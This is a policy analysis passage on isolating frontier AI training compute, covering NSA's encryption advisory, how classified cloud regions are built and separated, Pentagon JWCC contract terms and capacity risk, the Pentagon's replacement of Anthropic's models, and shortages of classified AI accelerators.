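Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that NSA told operators to look for several public-key methods, including elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. He inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier has heard something similar from an unnamed source. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because NSA's earlier guidance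 already specified P-384 and RSA (an older public-key method) with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack.

If Valsorda is right, SIPRNet and JWICS may be less exposed than ordinary websites. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that NSA has not approved any of the listed methods for national security systems. NSA's guidance does not describe them as broken. But Type 1 encryptors can also use secret algorithms, and nobody outside the government can check whether the findings apply to those. Valsorda considers P-384 and RSA temporary substitutes at best, since attacks tend to improve.

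### What this means for separation by encryption

An encryptor uses public-key cryptography only to negotiate a session key and confirm the identity of the device at the other end. It then encrypts the data with a different kind of cipher, in which both devices use that same secret key. All the methods on NSA's list are public-key methods, so the data ciphers are probably sound. But an attacker who has recorded a whole session can still decrypt it without finding a flaw in the data cipher, by solving the mathematical problem in the negotiation and recovering the session key.

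Upgrading the encryptors protects future traffic but not recordings an adversary already has. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, notes that NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. Model weights probably lose value much faster, as newer models overtake them. A recording of the weights could be worth billions of dollars to a rival developer if it took six months to decrypt, but would be of little use if it took thirty years.

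Frequent key changes help if breaking each key negotiation takes a lot of computation. If an encryptor negotiates a new key every hour, an attacker must break 8,760 negotiations to read a year of traffic. This works well for intelligence reports sent over months, but badly for model weights, because a fast encryptor can send a complete model in five minutes, probably under a single key.

The findings also expose a gap in the two-layer approach. Two encryptors from different manufacturers are unlikely to share a programming error, but they may well use the same kind of mathematics to negotiate keys, in which case one mathematical discovery would defeat both. The SL5 draft, published nine months before the announcement, requires encryptors from different suppliers. FIPS validation tests whether a product implements an approved method correctly and protects its keys, so a product can pass even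 if the method itself has an undiscovered weakness.

A better version would use different mathematics in each layer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, encourages such combinations in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The assessment concerns separate papers that Anthropic published on November 30, which describe a new quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind the main post-quantum standards. The attack is far from practical, since it would need far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations against even the weakest versions of those standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked NSA's warning to these papers, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to them. The papers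 still matter for planning because CIRG expects the attack to improve, although it isn't clear that improvements will ever threaten the standards in practice. CIRG advises designers to make each method easy to replace.

Operators can also avoid much of the problem by giving both encryptors the same secret key in advance, or by mixing such a key into the negotiation. An attacker would then have to steal the key as well as solve the mathematics. Distributing these keys is hard across hundreds of sites, but an AI developer with five or six facilities could probably manage it.

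Replacing equipment will take longer than changing keys. Many devices check a digital signature before they accept new firmware, the software built into the hardware. An attacker who could forge that signature might install malicious firmware on an encryptor. NSA warns that the methods for checking firmware can be hard to update once a device is in service, and that some hardware may need replacing. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from January 1, 2027, according to Otto. For existing high-value systems, a June 2026 presidential order sets deadlines of 2030 for key negotiation and 2031 for digital signatures, Matishak and Martin report. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to such methods in the first half of 2027.

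A closed network in one building sends no traffic outside that anyone could record, so these findings matter much less there. But it probably still uses public-key signatures to check software updates. Someone who can forge a signature could put a malicious update on a disk that staff would then carry in.

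## How commercial vendors build classified cloud regions

For decades, agencies themselves housed and ran the computers on SIPRNet and JWICS. Since 2014, they have also been able to rent computing in classified cloud regions that commercial vendors build.

Most public information about these regions comes from the vendors. A vendor's claim that its service has a particular authorization is probably true, because customers need that authorization before they can use the service and would notice if it didn't exist. Claims about reliability, or about how well a vendor isolates its customers from one another, are much harder to check because most of the relevant documents aren't public. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, for example, refers anyone who wants its latest authorization letter to the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which issued it.

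### What a public region gets from outside

A public cloud region is a group of data centers in one area with their own power and network links, but it depends on systems elsewhere. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, divides most of its services into a data plane, which does the work, and a control plane, which lets customers create, change and delete resources (AWS, 2024). The data planes are mostly local, but several important control planes run only in the Northern Virginia region.

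If an AWS region in Ohio were cut off from the outside world, servers already running there would keep running and existing permissions would still work. But customers couldn't add users or change permissions. They also couldn't create a storage bucket (a container for files), because AWS checks in Virginia that nobody else is using the name. theCUBE Research describes an AWS outage that reportedly began with a name-lookup failure in Virginia and caused errors in regions whose own hardware was healthy.

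An isolated region needs its own copy of all these systems. AWS calls a group of regions with a separate identity system a "partition", and login credentials from one partition don't work in another. The public regions form one partition, and GovCloud, which handles unclassified government data, forms another. Cloud Security Alliance's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud* also lists the intelligence agencies' cloud as a partition, and describes each partition as a complete version of AWS's software in its own data centers.

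The most detailed public account of building a partition covers AWS's European cloud, which is separate from its other clouds and serves customers who want their data kept and managed within the European Union. It is neither classified nor air-gapped, but AWS had to replace many of the same dependencies. According to AWS's *Design approach*, the European cloud has its own identity, account and billing systems, its own name-lookup service, and its own certificate authority, which certifies the identity of machines. A dedicated security center protects it, and only approved staff in the EU can control access.

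Two links to the rest of the company remain. AWS's global teams still write the software, and internal system metrics leave the EU so that those teams can help with monitoring and capacity planning. A strictly air-gapped region can't send metrics out over a network, so cleared staff presumably have to do that monitoring inside the region and diagnose most faults themselves.

Classified regions also have to work with the government's identity system. *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*, by the security assessment firm Coalfire, explains that an IL6 vendor must require people to log in with certificates issued for national security systems.

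A classified region still has to get new software from outside. In a public region, the vendor can send updates over its network. AWS staggers them across data centers so that one bad update doesn't disable the whole region. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* tells customers to download the software on an internet-connected system before deployment. Someone then has to carry or transfer it into the air-gapped environment.

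Spare capacity is harder to copy because the vendor has to pay for more hardware. The many customers in a public region have peaks at different times, so they can share a pool of idle machines. An isolated region has far fewer customers to share the cost. In an AWS example, a customer needs six servers spread over three groups of data centers. To survive the loss of any one group without starting new machines, the customer has to run nine, or 50% more. A training cluster can run with less spare capacity because a training run can stop and resume from a saved copy of the weights, though the operator loses money while the accelerators sit idle.

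### Full regions and delivered racks

AWS builds full regions. Its first, Top Secret-East, opened in 2014 under a contract with the intelligence agencies. Rama's *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks* describes it as essentially a replica of the public platform on the agencies' own premises. In 2017, AWS opened its first region for Secret data and made it available to agencies outside the intelligence community. It added Top Secret-West in December 2021 (SiliconANGLE, *AWS launches new ‘Top Secret’ region for government defense agencies*, 2021) and announced Secret-West on October 22, 2025 (AWS, 2025).

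AWS gives only rough locations for its classified regions. It says the two Top Secret regions are more than 1,000 miles apart and Secret-West is in the western United States. Both have several Availability Zones, AWS's name for groups of data centers that don't share power or cooling equipment. Top Secret-West has accreditation under ICD 503, the intelligence agencies' directive on system security, while the Secret regions have authorizations under both ICD 503 and IL6. AWS also needed a separate version of its software store, and opened one in the Secret Region with 170 products from 30 suppliers.

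Microsoft also runs full regions. It announced Azure Government Secret in 2019 with two regions and later added a third. According to Microsoft's *Azure Government Secret accredited at DoD IL6*, the three are more than 500 miles apart and cleared US citizens operate them. They have IL6 and ICD 503 authorizations and sit in facilities accredited under ICD 705. Agencies can connect through a classified network they already use or over a private line. Azure Government Top Secret had an ICD 503 authorization by August 2021, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021). Microsoft lists both clouds as authorized for special access programs.

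Google's main product for this market, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, is a set of racks and software. Google designs the system, and a hardware partner ships the racks to the customer's data center, where the customer or a partner can operate them. The software includes local versions of services that a public region would get from elsewhere. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, last reviewed in April 2026, includes billing and backup in its IL6 list.

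A hosted version is authorized for Secret and Top Secret intelligence work and for Top Secret defense work, according to Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*. On May 28, 2025, Palmer (2025), a Google vice president, announced the IL6 authorization, which covers both the rack system and a separate air-gapped appliance.

Oracle also offers isolated regions for classified work. When Google received its Top Secret authorization, FedScoop reported that Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft had also reached that level. Oracle's authorization is evidence that a government official accepted the risk of running its system, but it gives outsiders little basis for comparing Oracle's engineering with the other vendors'.

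A customer of AWS or Microsoft gets a large shared pool of machines and has to trust the vendor's staff to run it. Google's design can give the customer more control, but the customer must then find people with security clearances who can keep a cloud running without live help from Google's engineers.

### What separates customers inside a region

Many agencies can share one classified region. Software called a hypervisor divides each physical server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. Each customer also has its own accounts, virtual networks and encryption keys.

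According to Microsoft's summary of the IL6 rules, even the systems the vendor uses to manage the cloud may connect only to SIPRNet. Within the cloud, logical separation is enough between the military and other federal customers, but customers from outside the federal government must be on physically separate equipment. Microsoft's summary follows an older guide, and DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) has a newer section on separation that may differ in detail.

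Software can therefore be all that separates the Navy's data from the Army's, as it separates two companies' data in a public cloud. But almost anyone can rent a virtual machine in a public region and look for flaws in the hypervisor, whereas an attacker in a Secret region would need an approved account, or control of a machine that belongs to someone who has one. This restriction improves security but does little against a cleared insider.

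Customers also have to worry about the vendor's own staff. AWS says its employees have no technical means of reading customer data on servers that use its Nitro design. NCC Group, a British security firm, reviewed that design and found no gaps that would compromise AWS's claims. But the review covered only the design, and AWS cites it for its European cloud, so the review doesn't show how AWS has configured its classified regions.

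For large training runs, the shared identity system, storage and network are probably a bigger risk than another customer's work on the same processor. These runs usually occupy whole servers, whereas one serious flaw in any of those shared systems could expose every customer.

IL6 accommodates data rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity, and a Secret classification doesn't by itself require the high rating. Azure Government Secret has the high rating for both, and Microsoft says it is the only classified cloud service that does. An AI developer would probably rate its model weights high on both, so it would have to ask for more than IL6.

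### Contractors as tenants

Until 2026, defense contractors generally had to build their own computer rooms for classified systems they owned. On June 30 of that year, AWS opened its Secret cloud to them through a service called AWS Secret Cloud for Industry. The same day, NNSA (2026), the weapons laboratories' parent agency, announced a separate AWS environment for nuclear secrets.

Reports differ on which region the contractors use. Mitchell (2026), in *AWS launches Secret-West cloud for defence contractors*, named Secret-West, but Amazon, the better source on this point, announced that the service is in Secret-East, where Northrop Grumman became the first contractor to use it.

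To join, a contractor needs approval from DCSA, the agency that oversees contractors' classified work, and a private network connection from a secure facility it already has. DCSA (2024) clarified in a letter to industry that the contractor's government contract must also authorize the use of a commercial cloud. Edwards (2024) reports in *DCSA Issues Industry Security Letter on Use of Commercial Cloud Services* that if the contract doesn't, the contracting officer can approve it later, and an email is acceptable proof.

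Amazon says it can set up a new classified environment in days instead of months. That is plausible for the computers, which are already running, but approvals take longer. ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that DCSA took an average of 64 days to authorize a contractor's system. An industry representative at the same meeting said facility accreditation takes 12 to 18 months, the same range that Stolley and colleagues give. A contractor that already has an accredited facility could therefore start fairly quickly, while a newcomer might wait more than a year.

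It isn't clear from the announcements how the new service fits the rule on physical separation. Dave Levy, an AWS vice president, said contractors get "their own tenancy" in the region the military uses, MeriTalk reported. DISA may count contractors' classified work as federal work, in which case logical separation would be enough. Or AWS may have given the contractors separate hardware.

Firms without a secure facility have a few other options. The minutes describe a pilot program, created by Congress, that lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's systems. Under a new DCSA arrangement, such sites store no data locally. For the Top Secret cloud, AWS partners with Westway Services Group to give newer defense suppliers secure space to work from.

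### Could an AI laboratory be a tenant?

An AI laboratory with a facility clearance and a suitable contract could probably rent space in Secret-East for work on that contract. For example, it could adapt a model to Secret data there or train a small one for a military customer.

The service is for classified workloads that contractors own, and an AI laboratory's next commercial model normally wouldn't be classified. To train it there, the laboratory would need a government sponsor and a contract that covered the work. Everyone who logged in would also need a clearance, which would exclude many researchers at AI laboratories today.

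Getting the model out could be even harder. Officials generally have to review a file before it moves from a Secret system to an unclassified one. They can read a report or check a table of coordinates, but no reviewer can read terabytes of weights and confirm they contain nothing secret. Unless the government created a new procedure, only customers on classified networks might be able to use a model trained in the region.

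Classified regions may also be too small for frontier AI training. Levy said AWS is investing up to $50 billion to provide 1.3 gigawatts of AI capacity across GovCloud and its Secret and Top Secret regions, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*. New Carlisle alone already has about 80% as much, so one frontier developer could fill most of the planned capacity. Some of that capacity is in GovCloud, which isn't classified.

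A laboratory could instead ask a vendor to build it a private partition, or run an isolated system in its own data center, as Google's customers can. Neither requires the work to be classified, so the laboratory could set its own rules for staff and for releasing models. It would also need far fewer services than a government cloud, which has to support many agencies with different software. A training cluster needs systems to identify users, schedule jobs, store data and log activity. These still have to work without outside help, but they are few enough that a specialized team could plausibly build and maintain local versions.

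## What cloud contracts show about buying isolated compute

A laboratory that orders a private partition has to agree with the vendor on who pays for the hardware and who loses money if it sits idle. US agencies have negotiated similar terms with cloud vendors since 2013. Some of the records are public, including awards, legal protests, spending data and a redacted copy of a major contract.

### From one vendor to four

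The CIA made the first large purchase. In 2013 it chose AWS for Commercial Cloud Services (C2S), a contract worth about $600 million that gave all the intelligence agencies access to a commercial cloud. IBM had bid less and protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews disputes over federal contracts. GAO partly agreed, finding that the CIA hadn't compared the two companies' prices on the same basis for one large data-processing task and had relaxed a requirement for AWS alone. AWS sued, and in October 2013 a federal judge let it keep the contract.

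Quotes for computing by the hour are harder for an agency to compare than quotes for ten trucks. The agency first has to guess how much computing it will use, and a different guess may change which bid is cheaper.

For much of the next decade, AWS was the only commercial provider that met the requirements for Top Secret data, according to Nextgov's *A decade-old risk led to ‘phenomenal partnership’*. Software companies such as Palantir, Salesforce and Anthropic partnered with AWS in part because it could run their products in air-gapped settings. These partnerships presumably made AWS's region more attractive to agencies and harder for rivals to match. In 2020 the CIA divided the successor contract, Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), among AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM, which compete for individual orders. NSA gave a $10 billion contract to AWS alone. Microsoft won a protest, but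 NSA chose AWS again in 2022.

The Pentagon also tried to buy from a single vendor through its Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. In June 2019 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, warned that further delays would harm troops, as Eversden (2019) reported in *Massive Pentagon cloud contract could be awarded soon*. Microsoft won the contract that October, AWS sued, and a judge halted the work in February 2020. The Pentagon canceled JEDI in July 2021. It said its needs had changed, but the lawsuit could also have dragged on for years.

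JEDI's replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), has a ceiling of $9 billion. Demarest (2022) reported the four winners on December 7, 2022, in *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor*. The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* traces the effort to a September 2017 memo about accelerating cloud adoption, so the Pentagon took more than five years to get from the memo to a contract.

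A private laboratory can skip most of this because it can negotiate with one vendor in secret, and losing bidders have no right to protest. Because AI data centers are growing so quickly, that freedom probably matters more than any particular contract term.

### Ordering Secret capacity

*Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items* (2022), from Washington Headquarters Services (WHS), which handles contracting for the Pentagon, is the released copy of AWS's JWCC contract. It shows how the military orders classified computing. Suppose a Navy office wants to rent accelerators for Secret data.

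The service first has to be in AWS's JWCC catalog at the Secret level. To list it there, AWS needs a government authorization for the service and normally can't charge more than its public price.

The office then describes what it needs, and a contracting officer usually has to let all four vendors compete for the task order, which is a single purchase under the main contract. Officials from DISA, which runs JWCC, said in AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026) that this process takes 45 business days on average. More than one vendor can win, as in June 2026, when the Navy's cloud office gave task orders to all four (Smith, *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders*, 2026).

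The contract has separate line items for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret cloud services, with matching ones for technical support. The Top Secret items also cover SCI and special access programs. Each order has a spending limit, and the Navy office pays monthly for what it uses. AWS must warn the contracting officer when spending reaches 75% of the limit and stop work before spending exceeds it.

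The Pentagon also asks for "commercial parity", which it defines as equivalent hardware, services, pricing, interfaces and capabilities at every classification level. Vendors can request exceptions to some requirements. If a vendor misses its delivery schedule, the contracting officer can stop it from receiving new orders at any classification level. This is a serious threat to a vendor with a lot of unclassified business, but it doesn't guarantee that the vendor will deliver the missing service. Pricing may not be fully equivalent either, because the contract refers to a schedule of premiums and fees as well as discounts.

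Some of the security terms would suit an AI laboratory. A vendor must start making urgent security changes within eight hours of a government request, and the government can end the contract immediately if the vendor fails to meet the security requirements. The vendor must also let NSA-certified teams attack its cloud using the methods of a hostile state. The testers can start as outsiders, insiders or "nearsiders", who can touch the hardware but have no access to the data. A laboratory whose vendor owns the building and the chips has good reason to ask for the same right to test, since technicians with physical access would be among its main worries.

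### Ceilings, orders and spending

The $9 billion figure in most articles about JWCC is a ceiling shared by the four vendors. The government guaranteed each of them only $100,000 over the life of the contract. The first task orders, on which work began in March 2023, were worth up to $3.8 million per vendor, according to Defense Daily's *DISA Awards Initial Task Orders Under $9 Billion Enterprise Cloud Program*.

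By September 2026 the military had obligated, or legally committed, about $1 billion, according to figures from the contract-data company GovTribe cited in Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract*. AWS had 55% of the total ($564 million), Microsoft had 28% ($291 million), and Google and Oracle shared the remaining 17%.

DISA's own totals are much larger. The agency had logged more than $3.9 billion in orders as of the last fiscal year (probably fiscal 2025), according to MeriTalk's *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders*. In 2026 AFCEA quoted Alee Long, DISA's program manager for JWCC, as saying the military had placed over 200 orders with a life-cycle value of just over "$7 million". She almost certainly said or meant billion, because the first four orders alone could have reached $15 million.

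These totals can all be right. An order's life-cycle value generally includes option years that the customer may never use, while obligations include only money committed so far. A five-year order worth up to $50 million might have $10 million in obligations after its first year. GovTribe's figure may also be somewhat low because public databases omit classified orders and publish military contract data about three months late. Obligations are still the better guide to how much computing the military has bought.

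None of these figures shows how much was spent on isolated computing. Long said most of the JWCC workload is at IL6 and IL5, but IL5 is for unclassified data, and she didn't say how much is at each level.

The successor, JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace Core, has a ceiling of $21.6 billion over up to ten years. DISA had planned to request bids in the first quarter of 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon officials gearing up for JWCC Next enterprise cloud program solicitation*, but the request came out in September, with bids due on October 6. The Pentagon appears not to have publicly announced winners by early December. Awards under a companion contract for other cloud suppliers are planned for the third quarter of 2027. The delay need not interrupt service, since the Pentagon can extend the current contract until December 7, 2027.

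Even if the military spent the full $21.6 billion, that would be only about 55% of the capital cost of the New Carlisle site. JWCC's contract terms offer useful lessons, but the contract is too small to show much about how a vendor would price an isolated site of that size.

### Who pays for idle machines

To add capacity to a classified region, a vendor has to order hardware, bring it through the region's security checks and install it. It can't move idle machines over from its public cloud when a customer suddenly needs them, so it has to guess demand in advance. If it guesses too high, the extra machines earn nothing, because the vendor can't rent them to public customers.

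Suppose a server costs $100,000 a year to own and run, and the vendor sets its public price at about $143,000 for a full year's rental, which breaks even if customers rent the server 70% of the time. If customers in an isolated region rent the same server only 35% of the time, the vendor takes in $50,000 a year and loses $50,000. It would have to double the price to break even, which the JWCC rule on catalog prices normally prevents.

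JWCC leaves nearly all of this risk with the vendors. Customers pay only for what they use and can stop at any time without penalty. In a public cloud, a vendor can reduce its risk by selling "reserved instances", which give customers a lower price for committing to a period of use. WHS's contract keeps these out of the catalog, at least until the Pentagon works out how to use them without breaking fiscal and contract law. Agencies generally can't promise money that Congress hasn't yet approved.

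The vendor also has trouble reusing the machines. It needs approval to let anyone outside the military use classified JWCC hardware, to move the hardware to a different classification level, or to transfer it to an owner outside the Defense Department. It must purge or destroy classified storage media when the government requires it.

A sensible vendor would respond by installing less hardware or waiting for firm orders. Customers would then face shortages and long waits, even though the contract entitles them to commercial prices. Competition probably makes the problem worse. If the military needs 1,000 servers but nobody knows which vendor will win the orders, each of the four may have to prepare for more than 250. If each prepares for 400, together they install 600 more servers than the military needs.

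C2S also left AWS with much of the risk. La'Naia Jones, the CIA's chief information officer, told an AWS conference that "really the risk was on AWS", according to Nextgov. She didn't say how much revenue, if any, the CIA had guaranteed. But as the only vendor, AWS could expect to get whatever orders the intelligence agencies placed, which made the investment more attractive than if it had to compete with three others for each order.

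AWS evidently thinks such bets pay off, because it plans to invest up to $50 billion in government AI capacity, nearly 90 times what the military has obligated to it under JWCC. That comparison exaggerates the risk, because AWS has other government customers, including NSA and the civilian agencies that use GovCloud. Still, much of the investment must depend on purchases agencies haven't yet committed to.

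Private AI laboratories take on more of the risk, because they often commit to pay for years of capacity before the vendor builds it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI reportedly agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. A laboratory that orders more than it needs loses money, and so does the vendor if the laboratory can't pay.

Isolation would make both losses harder to recover. A vendor would struggle to find another tenant for a hall designed around one laboratory's security rules. The laboratory couldn't use spare accelerators to serve the public when training slowed down, as it can at a site used for both training and serving. A vendor would therefore probably ask for a longer commitment or more money in advance than it would for an ordinary cluster.

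But a laboratory's demand is also much steadier than that of dozens of military offices. It usually wants all the computing it can get, and it can schedule jobs to keep the accelerators busy. Paying for idle machines is a serious obstacle to a shared government region, but it is probably manageable for a laboratory that fills a whole site.

### Replacing Anthropic's models

The Pentagon had several cloud vendors but still depended on a single supplier, Anthropic, for the AI models on its classified systems. In 2026 it decided to remove Anthropic.

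Anthropic wanted contract safeguards against using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon held that software for defense must be available for "all lawful purposes". When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A California court ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but a federal appeals court upheld a second one in September, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

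Replacing Anthropic's models took the Pentagon months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on September 10 that the department had moved about 90% of the work to other suppliers and expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had first threatened to blacklist Anthropic more than six months earlier. Work on the Maven Smart System, a military data platform from Palantir, moved months before Michael's statement. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better, but he represents one side of the dispute, and there are no public test results to compare.

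Michael also said that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its competitors. This matters even more on an isolated network. A developer can't remotely switch off a model behind an air gap, so the customer can keep using its copy. But the customer depends on the developer for new versions, and an old model loses much of its value within a year or two.

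The JWCC cloud contract already rejects broad limits on use, such as a promise not to use a service in any way that could cause serious injury. It also forbids vendors to slow down or disable a service because they believe the government has broken the terms. The Pentagon has 90 days to correct an alleged breach, and up to 30 days after the contract expires to retrieve its data. Anthropic's two limits were much narrower than the ones the contract rejects, so these terms wouldn't obviously have settled the dispute.

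A laboratory that trains in one vendor's isolated hall would depend on that vendor for repairs, replacement chips and software updates. Hiring a second vendor would mean paying for a second hall with its own spare machines, and code written for Amazon's Trainium chips needs work before it runs well on Nvidia's. Contract terms like the Pentagon's bans on throttling and disabling would be far cheaper. The laboratory would also need guaranteed spare parts and updates for the life of the hall, since a vendor can do a lot of damage just by failing to deliver them.

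## The delay in services, models and accelerators

New products have usually reached users of classified regions months or years after the public, although JWCC asks vendors to offer the same products at every classification level. In 2026, US intelligence agencies didn't have enough of the accelerators that the newest AI models need. A laboratory that wants to isolate its own cluster has to work out how much of this delay comes from isolation and how much from the way the government buys computing.

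### Release dates compared

Reliable dates for the arrival of classified services are scarce. Microsoft and Google publish lists of authorized services, but such lists mostly show what is available now, not when each service arrived. Vendors also have more reason to announce a quick delivery than a slow one, so the delays in this table are probably shorter than typical.

| Product | Public release | Classified availability | Gap |
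|---|---|---|---|
| AWS cloud | 2006 | Top Secret region in 2014, Secret region in 2017 | 8 and 11 years |
| Microsoft Azure | 2010 | Secret regions announced in 2019, Top Secret authorization by August 2021 | About 9 and 11 years |
| Azure OpenAI Service (OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud) | January 2023 | Top Secret authorization in early 2025 | About 2 years |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | In Microsoft's Top Secret cloud in May 2024, before accreditation | 14 months |
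| Claude 3 | March 2024 | Secret (IL6), through Palantir, in November 2024 | 8 months |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, August 2025 | 4 months |
| Claude Mythos | April 2026, selected organizations only | NSA reportedly using it by May 1, 2026, network unknown | Unknown |
| Newest ChatGPT models in May 2026 | Already public | Unknown, held back by a hardware shortage | Unknown |
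| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon Trainium2 | December 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nvidia Grace Blackwell | 2025 | Too few in May 2026, first delivery unknown | Unknown |

Most of the eight-year gap for AWS passed before anyone had ordered a region, so the gap is weak evidence about engineering. The CIA didn't choose AWS until 2013, and the Top Secret region opened the following year.

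GPT-4 is a better test because Microsoft already had a Top Secret cloud to put it in. The copy Microsoft installed there had no internet connection and did not learn from users' questions. When it went live in May 2024, the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it. Authorization for the wider Azure OpenAI Service followed in early 2025. If the two approvals covered much the same system, testing and accreditation took roughly eight months, after the 14 months it took to get the model running.

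The gaps for later models are shorter, but they come from different networks and different kinds of users, so they are weak evidence of a trend. The o3 case mainly shows how fast a model can be moved when suitable hardware is already in place. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made this point about Los Alamos in a letter to congressional leaders (Lehane, 2026). A model is a few terabytes of data, which can be moved into a secure building in hours. Installing a new generation of accelerators there is much harder, and the table has no firm date for when any of them entered classified use.

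### Eight companies, no delivery dates

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. It covers IL6 and IL7, so the Pentagon itself now uses the unofficial label "IL7".

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that, according to a Pentagon spokesperson, some of the companies had contracts at the time of the announcement and others were still settling the details. The Pentagon gave no dates for when the models would be available and didn't say how much, if anything, it was paying. The agreements also don't automatically extend to the intelligence agencies. OpenAI's Pentagon contract, for example, didn't include the NSA, which needed a separate deal.

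The Pentagon has moved much faster on its unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, where it counted more than 1.3 million users in the first five months. GenAI.mil doesn't need machines on a classified network, while the May agreements gave companies permission to enter classified networks that were already short of suitable hardware.

### The shortage of Grace Blackwell systems

The New York Times revealed the shortage on May 22, 2026, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. According to current and former officials, the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for the chips that intelligence agencies need to run the latest models. Congress still had to approve the money. Meanwhile, the administration was redirecting $800 million in existing funds to get some computing capacity sooner. Experts expected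 the agencies to need larger sums later.

The agencies mostly run their classified AI models on AWS, but they lacked Nvidia's Grace Blackwell "superchip". The shortage made it harder for the CIA, NSA and other agencies to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT, which needed the chip. Anthropic's Mythos ran more efficiently on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, therefore let NSA keep using an Anthropic model despite the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk. Officials said a classified contract was nearly complete and would bar use of the model on Americans' data.

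Agencies could also do some of the work on unclassified networks, where the newest models were available, but former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets. Even the wording of a question can reveal what an agency is investigating.

The account relies largely on unnamed officials. The White House declined to discuss the shortage and complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims", though its statement didn't specifically deny the figures. AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

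The $9 billion was partly for data centers that could support the new chips, because a Grace Blackwell system needs a lot of electricity in a small space. Each superchip combines one ordinary processor with two GPUs. Nvidia's standard rack holds 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs, and draws about 120 kilowatts, roughly as much as 100 American homes. Many older server halls were built for racks of 10 or 20 kilowatts, which fans can cool, but a 120-kilowatt rack needs liquid piped to its chips. An older hall with five megawatts to spare could power only about 41 of these racks, or some 3,000 GPUs, and only after someone installed the pipes and brought enough power to each rack.

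In a SCIF, that work requires cutting new holes in an accredited perimeter. Officials have to approve the changes, and cleared staff may have to escort the builders while classified work continues nearby.

A vendor can't easily avoid this delay by converting one of its public data centers. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that companies couldn't quickly upgrade a public site for classified work. To convert a hall, the vendor would have to move out its existing customers, replace its links to outside identity and management systems, bring the walls and alarms up to standard, and get the building and the computers approved. Accreditation alone would likely take a year or more, so the accelerators might be a generation old before any agency could use them.

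### What Congress did next

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence voted 14 to 3 on its bill for fiscal 2027 two days before the story appeared. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) leaves the sums to a classified annex but gives the administration's total request for the National Intelligence Program, disclosed in April, as $81.9 billion. The $9 billion would be about 11% of that total, although it isn't clear whether the total already included it.

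The House Intelligence Committee disclosed a little more. Its bill would "significantly" increase funding for frontier AI models in intelligence and cyber work, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), but the unclassified text gives no figure. These are authorization bills, which set policy and recommend spending levels, so agencies still need appropriations before they can spend anything. As of early December 2026, Congress appears not to have said publicly whether it approved the $9 billion.

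The Pentagon made larger requests of its own, including $29.5 billion for secure data centers and AI supercomputers under the name "AI Arsenal" (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*). It requested $4.2 billion in a budget line called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, but it isn't clear whether this was part of the $29.5 billion. According to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*, the whole $4.2 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets Congress pass spending outside the annual appropriations bills.

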